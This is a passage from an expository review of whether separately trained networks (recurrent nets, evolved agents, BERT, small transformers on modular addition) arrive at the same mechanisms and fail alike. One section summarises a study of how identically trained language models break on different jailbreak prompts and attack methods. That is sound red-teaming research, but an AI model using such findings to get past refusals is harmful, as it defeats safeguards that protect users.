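| Start | b = c = 0.1, w = 0 | b = c = 2, w = 0 |
| After training | b = c = 1.00, w = 0.997 | b = c = 2.07, w = 0.274 |
| Output for a stored 1, delay of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for a stored 1, delay of 4 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

One neuron ends up holding the number, while the other lets it fade and amplifies what is left.

Ger and Barak proved a version of this rule for many neurons. They studied linear networks in which each recurrent weight is the product of one number for the sending neuron and one for the receiving neuron. Such a network with N neurons has 4N adjustable numbers, but four combinations of them completely determine its output. Six more combinations don't affect the output but do affect how the network learns. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a table of quantities keeps its starting values, much as b²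 − w does.

Ger and Barak tested this by training a network to imitate a filter with one decay rate, then a filter with another, then the first again. All ten combinations returned exactly to the values they had after the first round. When they added random errors to the training targets, the conserved table began to change. The six combinations that don't affect the output drifted, while the four that determine it stayed mostly the same. Ordinary training is noisy too, so the starting weights probably constrain the final network less tightly than the proof suggests.

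### Early steps constrain later ones

The inhibitory pair shows how an early step can rule out alternatives. The product of its two weights must exceed 16, so both must be negative or both positive. Changing the inhibitory version into the excitatory one by small steps takes each weight through zero, where the pair stores nothing unless a self-connection has taken over the storage. A search that requires the memory to work at every step is therefore unlikely to make this change, and whichever version appears first will tend to stay.

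Evolution can cross such a gap with a large mutation. But because a few successful parents produce most of each generation, the population soon contains only close relatives, and later generations build on whatever those relatives do. This may be why an early unseen-overtaking trial helped Goldenberg and colleagues' agents with that type of trial.

### Lenient tests and spare neurons

The single linear neuron has many perfect solutions because it is tested at only one delay. If its output must also be correct after a delay of 4, then b · c · e^(4(w − 1)) must equal 1 as well, and the two conditions together force w = 1 and b · c = 1. The stricter test leaves only one way of remembering, although b and c can still be any two numbers whose product is 1. A harder task can therefore make the dynamics of separate networks more alike without making their weights more alike.

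Adding a spare neuron makes alternative mechanisms possible again. For example, two linear neurons with self-weights of 0 and 0.5 both have states that decay, but their summed output is exactly right after delays of 2 and 4 if b · c is −20.1 for the faster neuron and 10.1 for the slower one. After a delay of 6, a stored 1 comes out as 0.45. With more neurons, a network could pass at more delays without holding any value constant, so the room for alternatives depends on the number of neurons relative to the number of conditions the test covers.

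Such solutions are possible, but a search may rarely find them, so larger networks need not vary more from run to run. In the experiments on network size described below, they varied less.

### Search methods have preferences

In the table above, the small starting weights led to the neuron that holds its number. Qian and Pehlevan showed that this preference extends to large linear networks. From small starting weights, gradient descent aligns the input, recurrent and output weights along one direction, and activity along that direction persists. Other solutions score equally well, but this one needs only small weights, and gradient descent from a small start tends to find solutions with small weights.

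Evolutionary search should favor weight settings where small random changes do little harm, because a parent has lasting descendants only if some of its mutated copies also do well. These settings need not be the ones with the smallest weights.

### A shared skeleton under different geometry

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues made the largest early comparison of trained recurrent networks. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes (64, 128 and 256 neurons) and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 configurations from 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task. One of their three tasks was the flip-flop, in which the network remembers the last pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels, as in the test by Ostrow and colleagues.

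They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity with SVCCA, which measures how well a linear transformation aligns two networks' responses to the same inputs. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function.

They then compared the flip-flop networks' fixed points, where the state stands still or nearly so. They started each network 100 times a short distance from each of its fixed points and recorded where it ended up. This gave a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and the chances of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures. The network they show has eight stable points, one for each combination of three remembered bits, and saddle points that route the state from one stable point to another.

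Three separate self-exciting neurons, one per channel, would have the same kind of arrangement. Each neuron has three resting points, one of them unstable, so together they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Of these, 8 are stable, 12 are unstable in one direction, 6 in two and 1 in all three. Any network that stores each bit in its own pair of attractors will have this arrangement, however it is wired.

On a task that required sine waves of different frequencies, the networks had one fixed point per frequency, and their state circled around it. The third task was to add up one of two noisy signals, chosen by a cue, and ignore the other. All architectures stored the running total along a line of nearly fixed points. The simplest used a single slow direction for this, while the more complex ones spread the total over many. The arrangement of fixed points on this task still differed between activation functions.

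Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that SVCCA can be misleading about function. On the integration task, untrained networks sometimes had higher SVCCA similarity to trained networks than trained networks with different activation functions had to each other.

Two features of the design favour agreement. First, the graph comparison requires networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those without the usual number (less than 10% of the flip-flop networks), which were the most likely to have worked differently. Second, they mainly compared different architectures, not different seeds of one architecture. The results show that changing the architecture often leaves the skeleton intact, but give less information about how often changing the seed alters it.

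### Changing one factor at a time

Huang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, changing one factor of training at a time and using 50 random starts for each condition. Most networks had 128 neurons.

Their four tasks were the flip-flop, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a given frequency, and tracking a position from signals about direction and speed. Each network trained until its error reached the task's threshold, then for a few more epochs. The final errors of runs in the same condition typically varied by 1% to 18% of their mean, and this variation did not follow the trends in the results.

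They used the three measures of degeneracy described earlier, which cover dynamics, weights and behaviour outside training. To test behaviour, they doubled the delay or the trial length and calculated how widely the errors spread across the 50 networks.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
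| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

#### Task complexity

The researchers made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay between the two pulses, or asking for the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. As noted earlier, all three changes made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. The extra output also created additional lines of fixed points, so the networks had more structure in common.

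This supports Cao and Yamins's Contravariance Principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike. The linear neuron also had fewer solutions when it had to be correct at two delays instead of one. In the experiments, however, the principle held for dynamics and behaviour but not for weights.

#### Feature learning

A network can solve a task in a "lazy" way, keeping the random responses it starts with and adjusting its weights slightly to combine them. Or it can learn features, reshaping its internal responses to fit the task. Huang and colleagues controlled this with a single setting. Lazy networks keep much of their own random start, so their dynamics differ. Networks that learn features end up with similar dynamics, but their weights move further from their different starting points.

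The same process explains part of the effect of task complexity, because random responses are not enough to solve a harder task. When the researchers made tasks harder, the weights moved further during training. But task complexity and stronger feature learning have opposite effects on behaviour. Stronger feature learning made networks fit the training trials too closely, so their errors on longer trials were larger and more varied.

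#### Network size

Larger networks were more alike on all three measures. The main comparison used 64, 128 and 256 neurons, and a finer one on the flip-flop task used sizes from 32 to 512. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which would make the networks' dynamics less alike, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning about equally strong at every size. Adding neurons without this scaling could make networks less alike.

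#### Regularisation

The researchers added a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, or one that pushes the weight table towards a few dominant patterns. Either penalty made the networks more alike on all three measures.

#### How far can we trust the weight results?

The distance between two weight tables grows with the size of the weights. If we doubled every weight and bias in the self-exciting neuron and the inhibitory pair, the distance between them would double from 10.4 to 20.8, although each would still store its bit in the same way. Harder tasks and stronger feature learning move weights further from their small starting values, and both kinds of regularisation penalise large weights. Changes in weight size alone could therefore explain part of each factor's effect on weight distance.

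The comparison of sizes has another problem, because Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of weights. If the typical difference between two corresponding weights stays the same, the distance grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the number of weights grows with its square. Going from 64 to 256 neurons would then cut the result to a quarter. Wider networks in their set-up started with larger weights, which offsets part of this drop, but the result for untrained networks would still fall by about half. The spread of errors on longer trials is not affected by this scaling, and it also fell with size.

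Huang and colleagues found that the effects on dynamics and weights went in the same directions on a fifth task, predicting the next step of a chaotic system. The effect of task complexity also held in a preliminary test with a more complex architecture. They had expected the mismatch with representational similarity, noted earlier, because that measure does not compare how activity changes over time.

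### When forty runs find one solution

In other experiments, separate runs hardly differed. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, the researchers trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. Two of the tasks were the flip-flop and the choice between two noisy signals. In the third, MemoryPro, the network has to remember an angle and report it after a delay.

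On every task, the ordinary networks learned the solution already known from earlier work. They used a cube of stable points for the flip-flop, two lines of fixed points for the noisy signals and a ring of fixed points for the angle. On the noisy-signal task, a linear function of one network's activity predicted another's almost perfectly, even when the two had different starting scales.

This is consistent with the differences that Huang and colleagues measured, because two networks can share a cube of stable points and still move between its corners at different speeds and by different routes. To see how large a distance arises by chance, Huang's team compared trajectories from the same network with each other. The distances between separately trained networks were about ten times as large on average, so the networks did differ.

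The task also matters. All three tasks in the collapse study require a network to hold information for a while, which attractors do well. According to that study, timing tasks give more varied solutions because they rely on transient activity rather than stored states. The varied solutions that Turner and colleagues found fell into a handful of types. *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* (Jarne and Laje, 2019) reports that small networks trained on timing, logic and memory tasks also solve the same task with different underlying dynamics.

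#### Forcing an alternative

The method mentioned earlier for finding other solutions is called Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation (INSD). It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the task as a reference.
2. Train a second network with an extra penalty. At each step, fit the best linear function from the second network's activity to the reference network's activity, and add a penalty that grows with the accuracy of this prediction.
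3. Train a third network with a penalty for predicting either of the other two, and so on.

The penalty leaves out the part of the activity that drives the output, because any network that solves the task must contain it.

The direction of the prediction matters because, if the penalty measured how well the reference predicts the new network, the new network could keep the old solution in a few dimensions and fill the rest with large, useless activity. The reference would then predict very little of the new network's total activity, even though the network still used the old solution. The researchers showed that CKA can also fall close to zero in this way.

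The changing patterns that these networks use instead of fixed points are mostly oscillations. On MemoryPro, the pattern that encodes the angle rotated throughout the delay. On the flip-flop, one alternative network had no stable point at any corner of the cube, and another had an unstable fixed point at each corner.

Most of these alternatives did worse than ordinary networks under the training conditions, and the output of the alternative flip-flop networks was visibly imperfect. Ordinary runs may therefore miss them partly because they are worse solutions, not only because gradient descent prefers simplicity. The researchers produced only two alternatives per task, so the experiment shows that ordinary runs miss some solutions but not how many. It also shows that a network can come close to solving the flip-flop task without eight stable points, although they are a natural way to solve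 it.

### Efficiency against robustness

Qian and Pehlevan, who also developed INSD, found that penalties on weights and on activity favour opposite solutions to their recall task, as described earlier. The activity penalty is the sum of all neurons' squared states over time, with the stored number set to 1 and the length of the output weight vector fixed at 1.

They proved that this quantity cannot fall below the delay divided by the number of neurons, and that a chain of neurons comes within a factor of about π of the limit. For a delay of 2, a single neuron cannot get below 5.4, while a chain of 100 neurons can reach about 0.06. The chain can keep its activity low only because it amplifies the number just before recall, which requires large weights. The best chain length therefore depends on how heavily weights are penalized, and reducing that penalty 16-fold roughly doubles the best length.

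As noted earlier, such chains are sensitive to noise, and any linear network that stays quiet during the delay must also be sensitive to it then. The network's output at recall is a weighted sum of the neurons' states at any earlier moment, and each weight measures how strongly a disturbance to that neuron at that moment would affect the answer. For a stored 1, the sum must equal 1, so if the vector of states has a length of only 0.1, the vector of weights must have a length of at least 10.

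The solution depends on what the search penalises. Ordinary training produces networks near the end of the range where weights are small and activity persists. Qian and Pehlevan report that the trade-off extends qualitatively to nonlinear networks. In their model of a premotor brain area, networks best matched the recorded activity when they were robust to noise and kept their own activity moderately low.

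An analyst could easily overlook such differences. As the researchers reduced the penalty on weights, the best networks used more separate patterns of connections, but the number of dimensions in which their activity mainly varied hardly changed. That number grew only when the researchers also penalised sensitivity to noise.

### Twenty networks that switch rhythm

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* describes a task with a lenient score. A network of 100 neurons receives a short pulse on one of four channels, and its average activity must then oscillate in the matching frequency band: theta (4–7 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (14–29 Hz) or gamma (30–50 Hz). The score depends only on the share of the signal's power that lies in the right band, so the size of the oscillation and the activity of individual neurons do not count.

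The researchers trained 20 networks from different seeds and let training adjust each neuron's time constant. All 20 learned the task. The networks combined three ways of switching rhythm:

- **Turnover.** Different groups of neurons oscillate in different rhythms.
- **Baseline shift.** Mostly the same neurons stay active, but the average activity across the network changes, and so does the frequency at which it oscillates.
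- **Phase change.** Neurons keep oscillating in a band but shift their timing relative to one another, so their contributions to the average cancel or add up.

Runs differed in how much the rhythms shared neurons. The researchers correlated how strongly each neuron oscillated in one rhythm with how strongly it oscillated in another. For beta and gamma, the correlation averaged 0.69 but ranged from 0.46 in one run to 0.92 in another, so some networks used nearly the same neurons for both rhythms, while others used largely different ones. Theta's average correlation with each of the other rhythms was only 0.10 to 0.30, and its pattern stayed largely separate in most runs.

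Networks with a higher median time constant tended to share more neurons between the beta and gamma rhythms, but the evidence is weak (correlation 0.45, p = 0.048, 20 networks). The researchers suggest that these networks have fewer fast neurons and must use them for both rhythms.

The fast rhythms depended on fast neurons. When the researchers held the fastest 10% of neurons at their average output, beta and gamma power typically fell to nearly zero. Doing the same to the slowest 10% typically left 96% of gamma power and 79% of beta power.

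The neuron equation explains much of this agreement. A neuron with time constant τ reduces the amplitude of an input oscillating at frequency f by a factor of √(1 + (2πfτ)²). At 40 Hz, a neuron with a time constant of 50 milliseconds passes on 8% of the oscillation, and one with a time constant of 5 milliseconds passes on 62%. At 5 Hz, even the slower neuron passes on 54%. Gamma is therefore easier to produce with fast neurons in any run, but a run need not use the same fast neurons for beta.

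The evidence for the baseline shift is narrower. The researchers analysed it in detail in one run, which they chose because its beta and gamma neurons overlapped heavily. The network's state oscillated around a different unstable fixed point in each rhythm, and the equations near these points predicted frequencies of 27.7 Hz for beta and 34.4 Hz for gamma, both within the right band. This analysis shows how the mechanism can work but not how many of the 20 networks relied on it.

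### Do these results apply to evolved networks?

None of these experiments used evolution, so it is unclear how far their results apply to evolved agents. Some probably do, because the argument that a stricter test rules out solutions does not depend on the search method, and neither does the limit on how well a slow neuron can follow a fast rhythm. But the conserved quantities come from the rule gradient descent uses to change weights. Random mutation does not follow that rule, so it need not preserve them.

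The networks Huang and colleagues compared were also larger, with 32 to 512 neurons, while most of the evolved agents described earlier have fewer than 20. The finding that larger networks agree more may not hold for very small networks, where an extra neuron can make a new mechanism possible, as it did for the linear neuron that had to be correct at two delays.

Evolved agents also affect what they sense. In Merritt and colleagues' task, some agents stopped beside their partner and others kept crossing. A network trained on fixed inputs cannot change its inputs in this way.

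A fair comparison of evolution and gradient descent would use the same network equation, task and set of random starting parameters for both. It would stop each run at the same score, then compare phase portraits as well as weights. The food task of Phattanasri and colleagues would suit this well because its reward varies smoothly with the mouth's error, so gradient descent could train the same three-neuron circuits that evolution did. The comparison would show whether both methods store the environment in two basins, and whether they create the basins in the same way.

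## Do networks that perform equally well also fail alike?

A difference in mechanism becomes visible only in situations where the two mechanisms produce different behaviour. For example, the slow neuron that stores one bit fails only at long delays. Researchers have looked for such situations in evolved agents, recurrent networks and language models, mostly by testing networks from many runs on conditions that training did not cover.

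### Agents whose task keeps reversing

In *Adaptability and Neural Reuse in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, Setzler and Izquierdo (2017) evolved agents with the body and eye of Beer's circle-catcher on two variants of a task. In variant A, the agent had to catch circles and avoid horizontal lines, and in variant B it had to do the reverse. Whenever the best agent in the population reached a fitness of 95%, the program switched to the other variant. Each of the 40 runs lasted 2,500 generations.

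In the run Setzler and Izquierdo describe most fully, the population needed about 500 generations to master each variant for the first time. After that it needed between 1 and 30, and the task switched 98 times in all. To find out what had changed, they compared the best agent from the first period on variant A with the best from the second. The two agents were equally good at the task. They made many copies of each agent and shifted every parameter by a small random amount. Most copies of the earlier agent still did well on A, while the later agent's copies had a much wider spread of scores.

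Any agent's fitness values on A and B add up to 1, so a low score on A is a high score on B. The wide spread therefore means that small changes could turn the later agent into one that catches lines. Changes of the same size mostly left the earlier agent, a specialist, catching circles. Testing directly on variant B could not have distinguished the two agents, because any agent that scores 95% on A scores 5% on B.

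The adaptable agents kept their way of moving when the task reversed, sweeping back and forth under the object several times and then either centring themselves or leaving. The best agent for A and the best agent for B that followed it had nearly identical networks and differed only in their final choice.

The fitness score never rewarded adaptability, so Setzler and Izquierdo attribute it to the changing task. A switch probably makes almost the whole population perform badly at once, so the next parents are the few agents whose mutations happen to suit the new variant. Lineages that need only a small change would then adapt first and fill the following generations. The program also switches back as soon as an agent reaches the threshold, which probably leaves the population little time to move away from the region where the two kinds of solution lie close together. A fixed task instead favours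 agents that small mutations hardly change.

Alternation did not always have this effect. Of the 40 runs, 17 never reached the threshold, and only 9 of the remaining 23 adapted faster as the run went on. The best agents from these nine runs had very different parameters. Setzler and Izquierdo compare three runs. Two produced agents that moved in the same way but were wired differently, and the third produced agents that moved differently.

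### Recurrent networks on inputs they never met

Turner and colleagues found different classes of solution in trained recurrent networks, and these classes respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. They trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks. In interval reproduction, two pulses arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must wait the same interval before producing its own pulse. In interval discrimination, it must indicate which of two intervals was longer, and in delayed discrimination, which of two pulses was stronger. They stopped training every network at the same low error.

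The researchers then tested the networks on longer intervals, longer delays and stronger pulses than those in training. They also ran each network far beyond the end of a normal trial and summarised its behaviour as a graph. Each node represents a region of state space with one output, and each link represents an input or the passage of time. Most networks fell into a few classes.

| Task | Number of main classes | Share of the 400 networks |
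|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

Two of the networks that reproduce intervals fail in different ways because their mechanisms differ. One follows a single path through its state space twice. The opening pulse starts a countdown from the longest trained interval, and the second pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on the path. If the second pulse comes too late, the countdown runs out and the network responds before the interval has ended. The other network's state moves around a limit cycle while it waits. This network does not respond early, but it reaches the same state after a long wait as after some shorter one, so it cannot distinguish the two intervals.

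Turner and colleagues tested whether a network's class could be predicted from its activity on the trained inputs alone. They described that activity with features such as the curvature and speed of its path and the similarity between the two waiting periods. They then trained a classifier on 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. The classifier did better than chance on every task but was far from perfect. For interval discrimination, it could tell networks with a limit cycle from those without. For interval reproduction, it confused the two largest classes, which behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only after the network has given its answer, so no analysis of the trained period could detect that difference.

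On the task with two noisy signals, by contrast, all the networks used the line of nearly fixed points familiar from that task. Their errors on unusual inputs differed only in size, though considerably, even between networks with very low training error. Turner and colleagues suspect that the tasks with several classes allow more varied solutions because they require an informative output only once, at the end of the trial, but they did not test this.

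### A hundred copies of BERT

An early and much-cited case involved BERT, a transformer, which is the type of network behind current language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one trained copy of BERT and fine-tuned it 100 separate times, meaning that they trained it further on a specific task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 versions differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer.

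The networks all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples like those they were trained on. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. Accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. It ranged from 4% to 76% on another type, in which the first sentence also had a phrase such as "by the manager".

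The failures correspond to a difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later work that divided these 100 networks into those that could handle such examples and those that relied on the shortcut. Grouping together networks whose weights are connected by a path along which the error stays low produces nearly the same division.

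D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from an older explanation of why networks fail in use, that the training data contain a misleading cue. For example, doctors draw ink marks around suspicious patches of skin, and one image classifier learned to rely on the marks. Every network trained on such data should pick up the cue, so all should fail alike. In an underspecified problem, the data don't determine which cue a network learns, so the cue can vary by chance from one training run to the next.

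D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in random seed and gave them stress tests, which check for a particular kind of failure. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also repeated McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment with five runs of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and fine-tuned each resulting network 20 times. The rank correlation between a network's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on the shortcut test was only 0.07. Part of the variation came from the pretraining seed, which the earlier experiment had kept fixed.

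Ordinary test scores are often a poor way to rank training runs, even for ordinary performance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on one task. The best 15% on one set of examples were only 0.09% better than average on a second set, so their lead was almost entirely luck with the first set. Runs of the larger version had much bigger real differences, and their scores on the two sets were more closely correlated.

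### Do newer language models vary from seed to seed?

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was consistent within each size. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had shown sudden jumps in error during training.

The individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For models that differed only in seed, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. The models were small, and all of them were guessing on the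 harder tests.

The same question matters more for safety, because developers and outside testers usually examine one trained model and attribute its weaknesses to its data and safety training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models with one billion parameters. They took 75 pretrained models, three seeds for each of 25 mixtures of training text, and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 prompts written to get around its refusals, 20 times per prompt. For every pair of models, they then correlated the prompts' success rates, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

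| What the two models share | Correlation of failures across prompts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Training text, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training made hardly any difference. Most of the drop came from using a different pretraining run, and changing the training text as well made hardly any further difference. The order in the table held for all 25 mixtures. In a smaller experiment, it also held when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data.

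They also repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, starting weights and data order. The copies correlated with the original and with each other at only 0.844 on average, so the seed does not determine which weaknesses a model ends up with. Computations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable, and the tiny differences apparently grow during training until the result is almost as different from the original as a run from another seed.

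This matters for testing. When two models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, the most successful of 91 attack methods was the same for both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when they shared a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues could also match all 75 pretraining runs to their second safety-trained copies by their failures alone, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to do this 98% of the time.

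The training text explained about 49% of the variation between models in their average failure rate, and the pretraining run explained about 32%, though both estimates have wide margins of uncertainty. The automatic judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53%, while a correction based on human labels put it at about 28%. This error does not seem to affect the main comparison, since pairs from the same pretraining run still agreed more when the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand. But all the models were small and came from one family, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models of the size that companies deploy.

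### Mistakes that separate networks share

A correlation of 0.811 also means that two separate runs fail on many of the same prompts. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often made one model fail and tried them on a model trained on the same data in a separate run. The prompts made the second model fail only about 7% less often.

McCoy and colleagues' BERTs also tended to make the same mistakes on ordinary tests. Any two of them gave the same answer on 93.1% of the standard examples. If each network's errors had fallen at random, they would have agreed on at most about 73%. Out of 9,815 examples, there were 526 that all 100 networks got wrong. But these networks all started from one pretrained BERT, so they may have inherited many of their mistakes from it.

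The image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues are better evidence because each started from its own random weights. They misclassified 24.1% of photographs, and two of them disagreed on only 16.0%. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 36.6%. Networks that share only their architecture and data therefore still make many of the same mistakes.

Networks fail alike for different reasons. Some of the 526 examples have doubtful labels, so a network that answers sensibly will be marked wrong. Others require knowledge that text rarely spells out, such as the length of a forearm. Some failures outside the training data are also universal. None of the 100 BERTs got more than 4% right on passive sentences, where they had to judge, for example, whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. The training data seem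 to cause this failure, although McCoy and colleagues did not test why it was so much more uniform than the others.

Shared difficulty also explains part of the agreement between Chang and colleagues' models. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, and some attack methods are stronger, whichever model receives them. The researchers subtracted both effects on the prompts where they could estimate them. The gap in correlation between pairs of models from the same pretraining run and pairs from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from different runs are similar largely in which requests are easy to refuse and which attack methods are strong, and much less in which combinations of the two succeed.

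### What a test can and cannot reveal

A test can separate two networks only if training hasn't led them to the same result on it. Tests on data like the training data usually can't separate them, because training has pushed every run towards the same answers. A much harder test can also fail to separate networks if they all get it wrong. All 100 BERTs failed on the passive sentences, but their scores on the sentences with subject and object swapped spanned 66 percentage points.

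Even on a good test, networks with nearly the same average score can give different answers to individual questions. On a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers scored 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet two of them gave different answers on 50.9% of the images. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so comparing them question by question also requires accounting for how much each model's own answers vary, as Chang and colleagues did.

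Networks with the same mechanism can fail differently. Two copies of the self-exciting neuron, both with a self-weight of 6 but with biases of −3 and −2.7, each have two attractors and store a bit in the same way. A steady input of 0.2 raises their totals of bias and input to −2.8 and −2.5. The neuron keeps both attractors only if this total is below about −2.58, so the first copy still works, but the second, which had a smaller margin for error, now signals a pulse on every trial. The correlations between refusals could likewise come from models that refuse in the same way but with different thresholds.

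Identical behaviour does not prove that two networks share a mechanism, however many inputs the experimenter tries. Recording the neurons helps, but it is not always enough. Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, evolved agents for two tasks. In one agent, the neurons were active in the same way during part of each task while the body did quite different things. Ger and Barak's two networks diverged only when training continued. In such cases, the experimenter has to change the network itself, by removing a neuron, altering its parameters slightly or training it on something new. Setzler and Izquierdo could tell their specialised agent from their adaptable one only in this way.

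## Do separately trained transformers work in the same way?

Language models from separate training runs fail on different prompts, but these failures don't show how the models differ inside. To compare mechanisms, researchers have turned to tasks simple enough that they can work out everything a small network does. The most studied is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

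### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Each network learns to represent each number as a list of values, called an embedding. In many of the trained networks, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles. The paper describes two ways to compute the sum of two numbers from their points on a circle.

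Each hour on a twelve-hour clock is 30 degrees, so in the sum 10 + 3, the number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The cosine and sine of each angle give the coordinates (0.50, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.

The clock algorithm adds the angles:

1. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points. The new horizontal coordinate is 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the new vertical coordinate is −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. This point is at 30 degrees, which is where 300 + 90 degrees ends up.
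2. It scores each possible answer by how closely its position matches the new point. The answer 1 scores 1.00, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and all others score less.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, so it does not have to multiply one input by the other:

1. The midpoint of the two points is (0.25, 0.07). It lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer.
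2. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint for 0 + 1 is also at 15 degrees but farther out, and the midpoint for 4 + 9 is directly opposite, at 195 degrees. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza.
3. Doubling the angle gives the answer, because 15 and 195 degrees both double to 30. The network can do this approximately with absolute values. The absolute value of the horizontal coordinate minus that of the vertical one is 0.18. The same calculation gives 0.09 after turning the point back by 45 degrees. The resulting point, (0.18, 0.09), is at about 27 degrees, closest to the answer 1.

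These networks can easily compute absolute values because their neurons pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so two neurons can compute one absolute value.

The pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers cause almost the same problem. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

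The same weakness lets us distinguish the two algorithms from their outputs. In the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer shrinks as the midpoint moves towards the centre. The midpoint is 0.97 from the centre for 0 + 1, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. In the clock algorithm, the distance between the inputs has no effect on the score. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a number called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 when the distance accounts for most of the variation in the correct answer's score and near 1 when it accounts for little. Their example of a pizza network scored 0.17, and their example of a clock network scored 0.85.

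These two networks differ in architecture as well as in their random start. Attention is the part of a transformer that computes how much weight each input gets. Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights in the pizza network so that both inputs always counted equally, but let training change them in the clock network. Learned attention makes multiplication possible, because a weight computed from one input multiplies the values of another. When the researchers increased the strength of learned attention from zero to full, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength.

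This comparison left out most networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the test for circular embeddings. The test was strict, so some that failed may have come close to passing. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study.

### One method, different parts

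In mathematics, a group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row is the same as doing a third, and each has an opposite that undoes it. Adding hours on a clock forms a group, as do the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two operations from a group and output the result.

One method works for any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices of two operations gives the matrix of their combination. A network using this method looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each possible answer by how well that answer's matrix matches the product. On a clock face the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the clock algorithm.

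A group usually has several representations, and a network can use any set of them that is enough to identify the answer. For five objects, the simplest useful one is a single number, 1 for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. If one input has 1 and the other −1, the product is −1, so the answer must take an odd number of swaps. That leaves 60 candidates, so the network also needs a richer representation, such as the "standard" one with four-by-four matrices.

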